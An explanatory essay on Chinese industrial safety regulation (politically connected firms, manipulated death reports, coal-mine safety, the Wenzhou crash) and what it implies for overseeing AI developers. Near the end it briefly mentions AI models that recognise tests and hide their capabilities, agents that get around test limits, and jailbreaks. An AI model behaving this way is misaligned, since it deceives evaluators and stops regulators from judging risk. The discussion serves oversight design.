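In the 30 trading days after a fatal accident, the shares of connected companies lost over 8% more than those of unconnected companies. Connected companies were usually more profitable, but this advantage disappeared in the year after an accident. Fisman and Wang think this was because the companies could no longer use their connections to avoid spending on safety.

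The fall in share prices also counts against the idea that companies hired former officials because they were about to start more dangerous work. If that were the reason, investors should have worried less about an accident, since the company now had someone to deal with the consequences. Concealment doesn't easily explain the gap either. Accidents with three or more deaths are harder to hide, and they were more than three times as common at connected companies. Still, nobody assigned these executives to companies at random, so the study can't prove that the connections caused the deaths.

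### Why inspectors might leave a connected firm alone

The study includes a simple model of how a safety official decides whether to inspect a firm. The official loses an amount a by inspecting, which is larger for a connected firm because its executives have powerful friends. A fatal accident reduces the official's career prospects by an amount D. If a firm that neglects safety has a chance p of a fatal accident each year, the chance of at least one in two years is p(2 − p). The official never inspects the firm if a is greater than p(2 − p)D.

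Suppose p is 0.1, so the chance over two years is 0.19, and D is 10. The expected damage to the official's career is then 1.9. If inspecting an ordinary firm costs 1, the official will inspect it at least some of the time. If inspecting a connected firm costs 3, the official never will. Doubling D to 20 raises the expected damage to 3.8, and the connected firm has to start worrying about inspections. (These numbers are invented.)

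Beginning with Guangdong in 2005, several Chinese provinces adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules, which stopped officials from advancing if their area missed its safety target. In provinces that adopted such a rule during the study period, the death rate was 86% lower afterwards at politically connected companies and 30% lower at unconnected ones. Workplace deaths were already falling, so the rules can't account for the whole drop. But connected companies still showed a larger drop after Fisman and Wang allowed for different trends in each province.

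The rules may also have weakened environmental enforcement. In provinces that had them, connected companies were about 15 percentage points less likely than unconnected ones to be fined for pollution. Elsewhere there was almost no gap. Fisman and Wang suggest that companies that could no longer use their connections to avoid safety rules used them to avoid environmental rules instead, though the evidence is weaker when they compare each company with itself over time.

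An AI regulator could have the same problem. If officials insisted on cyber tests at a well-connected developer, its managers might use their influence to avoid biological tests. The regulator would see better results on cyber risk, which it was measuring, but might miss the change in biological risk.

### Death ceilings and manipulated reports

Officials can also meet a safety target by changing the figures. In 2004 China's central government began setting "death ceilings", which limited the number of accidental deaths in each province. Exceeding a ceiling could hurt officials' chances of promotion. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) compares how often provinces reported totals just below and just above their ceilings.

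In a province with a ceiling of 500 deaths, better safety might reduce the expected number to 480, but luck would still produce 470 in some years and 510 in others. Across many provinces and years, totals slightly above a ceiling should be nearly as common as totals slightly below it. Officials can't control accidents precisely enough to hold the total at 499, but they can stop reporting deaths once it reaches that number.

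Fisman and Wang found a sharp break at the ceiling for every category of accidental death, which suggests manipulation. Real safety measures could explain part of the break. A province that had recorded 490 deaths by November, for example, could save lives by closing its most dangerous mines until January. But accidents would still push some provinces over the ceiling, so closures alone should produce a less abrupt break.

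This method doesn't measure the total number of deaths that officials hid. Provinces well below their ceilings had less reason to hide deaths, so their figures could be fairly accurate. The study also found that accidental deaths fell more in provinces that gave city officials safety incentives too. Some of that fall may be real, but city officials with more at stake also had more reason to under-report. In an interview for the American Economic Association, Fisman said that people who design such incentives must expect both real improvements and under-reporting.

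The same check could help with AI. Chinese developers must get at least 90% acceptable answers on one of the registration tests. If regulators published the scores, an unusual number just above 90% would suggest that developers were working towards the pass mark and stopping there. It wouldn't prove that anyone had lied, because a developer can keep adjusting a model until it passes.

Stricter rules can also make reporting more honest. Chinese firms already had to report workplace deaths before 2008, but the penalties for not doing so were small. When the government tightened the rules that year, the share of companies in the 2015 study that reported at least one death rose eightfold, far more than workplace danger could plausibly have risen in a year. A company's silence before 2008 was therefore weak evidence about its safety, which is a good reason not to infer much from an AI developer's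 silence about severe risks.

### How coal mining became safer

Coal mining in China is the best evidence that a centralised system can make a dangerous industry much safer. Shi and Xi's *Race to Safety* reports that China's coal-mining death rate in 2000 was 11 times Russia's and 140 times that of the United States. Official figures show that deaths fell from 6,995 in 2002 to 333 in 2018, while output more than doubled. Deaths per million tonnes fell from 4.94 to 0.093.

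Data manipulation can't explain most of the fall in reported deaths in China's coal mines. At the 2002 death rate, mining the coal produced in 2018 would have killed more than 17,000 people, and officials could hardly have hidden that many deaths in a single year. Even if they had reported every death in 2002 and only half of them in 2018, the annual number of deaths would still have fallen by about 90%. *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record* (Wright, 2021) also concludes that the official data almost certainly reflect a remarkable improvement.

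State ownership was associated with safer mining, at least at the largest mines. In the mid-2000s, official figures showed about one death per million tonnes at large state mines and more than five at small township and village mines. The large mines had better machinery, more money and trained staff, so ownership may have mattered less than size. Small mines may also have found it easier to hide deaths, in which case the real gap was wider.

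Local governments legally owned most of the small mines, supervised their safety and depended on their revenue. Jia and Nie, as summarised by Shi and Xi, found that safety got worse when the central government handed control of state mining companies to lower levels of government, because the companies colluded with local officials. The state owned the companies before and after the change, so ownership can't explain the decline in safety.

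A stronger regulator made it harder for local governments to ignore accidents. In 1998 the government abolished the coal ministry, which had been responsible for both output and safety. The agency that took over safety gained full ministerial rank in 2005 and supervised its own inspectors instead of leaving them to local leaders.

The second change affected officials' careers. New rules in 2005 set out punishments for county and township officials after coal disasters and made provincial leaders answerable for severe accidents. In 2008 the governor of Shanxi province lost his post after a disaster that killed 277 people.

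Shi and Xi looked for signs of these career pressures in quarterly deaths in 163 coal-producing cities from 2001 to 2011. They found that a city improved when others in its province improved, but that nearby cities across the provincial border had no effect. This is consistent with competition for promotion, because provincial leaders compare the cities under them when they decide whom to promote. The link between cities in the same province was stronger after the 2005 rules and in the period before a national Party congress, when many officials hoped for promotion.

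Cities in the same province share regulators and safety campaigns, so some of the link may have other causes, although Shi and Xi tried to allow for them. They also tested whether false reporting could explain the pattern, for example by checking whether it was stronger in the last quarter, when officials would have most reason to adjust the annual total. They concluded that false reporting probably couldn't explain it, though some manipulation may have occurred.

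Comparing cities with one another works poorly when every city in a province is dangerous, because none of their leaders looks especially bad. Similarly, no AI developer would stand out if officials judged each one against the others and none tested for severe risks.

Better incentives were one of several causes. Wright also gives an important role to China's economic development, changes in the labour market and the financial health of the coal industry. Miners with better jobs available elsewhere could refuse dangerous work, and profitable mines could afford safer equipment. But Wright thinks state commitment and policy were central to the speed and size of the improvement.

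Public anger also helped make coal deaths a political priority. Newspapers covered coal accidents more than other workplace accidents, and even official papers criticised local governments. After an accident in Henan killed more than 140 workers in 2004, *Legal Daily*, a paper under the Ministry of Justice, questioned whether it had been a natural disaster. In 2007 *People's Daily* asked whether local officials should resign over a disaster in Shanxi. The press was not free, and the central government allowed this criticism when it wanted local governments to change, but the public at least knew that miners were dying.

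### A voluntary energy agreement that became compulsory

China's Top-1000 energy programme began with a pilot project that was much closer to voluntary practice. In 2003 two steelworks in Shandong province, Jinan and Laiwu, took part in the pilot, which was based on voluntary agreements in other countries. Chinese, Dutch and American experts helped estimate how much energy the works could save. The companies then agreed on targets and made plans to reach them.

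When China's government extended energy-saving agreements nationwide in 2006, it chose about 1,000 companies by their energy use and required them to sign with local governments. Officials' performance reviews included the results. Participation was high and covered the largest energy users, which together had used about a third of China's energy in 2004. But since the companies could hardly refuse to sign, nobody could tell from their participation which ones cared about saving energy.

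The programme aimed to save energy equal to 100 million tonnes of coal by 2010, and the government later reported savings of more than 150 million tonnes. Companies may have made some of these savings without the programme. Suppose a steelworks had been cutting its energy use per tonne of steel by 2% a year before the programme began. At that rate, the cut would reach 9.6% after five years. If the steelworks reported a 12% cut, the programme could account for only 2.4 percentage points of it.

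No good estimate separates the Top-1000 programme's total effect from existing trends in this way. Price, in *China's Top-1000 Energy-Consuming Enterprises Program*, projected early on that the programme could supply between 10% and 25% of the savings China needed to cut energy use per unit of GDP by 20%. This suggests that the programme's target was modest. Its companies used a third of the country's energy, so they would have supplied a third of the savings just by matching the national rate of improvement, although some of that improvement could come from growth in industries that use little energy.

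Companies also reported their own results. The compliance data show signs of manipulation for 2006 to 2010 but not for the expanded programme of 2011 to 2015. Possible reasons include better checking, the greater experience companies and officials had by then, and easier targets, which would have reduced the need to cheat.

The programme turned a small voluntary experiment into an industry-wide rule within a few years, much as an earlier self-discipline pledge contributed to China's rules on algorithms. Officials could also turn the Shanghai AI Laboratory's red lines into rules for the whole industry.

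### Foreign customers and environmental standards

Chinese firms have also adopted environmental standards that the law didn't require. The best known is ISO 14001, an international standard for how a company manages its effects on the environment. An outside auditor certifies the management system, but certification doesn't measure how much the company pollutes.

*Globalization and the Environment* (Christmann and Taylor, 2001) surveyed firms in China about their environmental practices, including this kind of standard. Firms did more if they had multinational owners, sold to multinational customers or exported to developed countries. These results compare firms by their foreign ties, so they don't show whether state firms did better or worse than private Chinese firms.

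The result supports the idea that foreign business customers can encourage voluntary practice. MiniMax seems to be an exception because it had foreign customers but did not publish its safety framework, though many of those customers were individual app users. A multinational manufacturer can refuse to buy from factories without a certificate, and one such rule can affect hundreds of suppliers. No certificate for tests of severe AI risks is as well established, so even a worried customer would struggle to know what to ask for.

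### The Wenzhou rail crash

On 23 July 2011, one high-speed train ran into another near the city of Wenzhou, killing 40 people and injuring 172. Lightning had damaged signalling equipment at a nearby station. Because of a design flaw, the control system kept using the last data from before the failure, when the track was empty, so it showed a green signal even though a train had stopped on the line ahead.

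The State Council published its inquiry's findings that December. It blamed the state-owned supplier for the faulty design, the Ministry of Railways for letting the equipment into service without proper checks, and local rail managers for poor safety management. It also found that the ministry had put construction speed ahead of safety. The ministry built the network, ran the trains and approved the equipment, so the officials who should have delayed a line for safety were also responsible for opening it on time.

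The inquiry recommended punishment for 54 people, including Liu Zhijun, the minister who had led the expansion. He had lost his job in a corruption case five months before the crash. The government broke up the ministry in 2013 and gave safety regulation to a separate agency.

The government had acted much faster on the trains themselves, ordering lower speeds and suspending approval of new railway projects within three weeks of the crash. Few governments could slow an entire industry so quickly. But it had this power before the crash too, and suspended approvals only after a visible disaster.

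The Wenzhou crash shows how little supervision helps when the supervisor has promised to deliver the same project on time. One crash can't show that state control makes railways dangerous. Private railways have also had signalling failures, and China has since run a very large high-speed network with few fatal accidents. In AI, the National Development and Reform Commission coordinates the adoption targets and the Cyberspace Administration handles registration, so the two jobs are at least in different offices. A local government that both invests in a developer and reviews its registration papers more closely resembles the old railway ministry.

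### Which lessons carry over to AI

Political protection probably extends to AI developers too, for example one whose founder has met the country's leaders. The state's formal stake in a developer may be a poor guide to this risk, since in the study of worker deaths political connections still had an effect after adjusting for state ownership.

Career incentives are harder to transfer to AI because severe AI accidents are rare. In the inspection example, a negligent firm had a 10% chance of a fatal accident each year. If the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe were 0.1%, the chance over two years would be about 0.2%. Even with a career penalty of 20, an official's expected penalty would be only 0.04, far less than the cost of inspecting an ordinary firm. A more severe punishment won't close this gap, because an official can lose no more than their whole career.

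A regulator could avoid the problem by punishing officials and firms for missed precautions instead of accidents. Mining rules did some of this, such as by requiring companies to set aside money for safety. But engineers already knew how to ventilate a mine and support its roof. There is much less agreement on how to keep a highly capable AI system under control, so a firm could pass inspection without taking an important precaution.

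The study of connected companies also had enough deaths to compare. It covered 1,332 deaths, and at least one worker died in 13.5% of the company-years it examined. No Chinese AI developer is known to have caused a catastrophe, so the same analysis can't be done for them, and nobody should want to wait for enough catastrophes to make it possible.

Regulators might be able to use smaller failures as a substitute, such as successful jailbreaks, agents that get around the limits of a test, or attempts to misuse a model. However, Fisman and Wang chose to measure deaths partly because companies can hide injuries more easily. A developer can hide a failed internal test more easily still. Even in ordinary industry, deaths and injury claims were only loosely related. When a province's deaths rose by 10%, its injury claims rose by about 2%. Nobody knows whether the number of minor AI failures helps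 much in predicting a catastrophic one.

An AI model may also recognise a test and hide what it can do, a possibility that China's own safety framework mentions, whereas in a mine only the managers might behave differently for an inspector. Even an honest developer could therefore give an honest official the wrong answer. Death ceilings had no equivalent problem because they required only an accurate count of deaths.

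Closures are another tool that would work less well for AI. The government made coal mining safer partly by shutting small, dangerous mines. It could shut a small AI developer just as easily, but copies of the developer's open-weight models would remain in use around the world. To prevent this, officials would have to act before the models were released, when they have the least evidence of harm.

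Targets and comparisons would probably still influence officials if the central government could measure what it wanted. If Beijing ranked cities by how many local developers had passed a credible outside test for biological risks, mayors would have a reason to care about those tests, but also a reason to choose a lenient tester. Coal mining became safer despite similar temptations, but that industry had decades of deaths to learn from and could survive its worst accidents.
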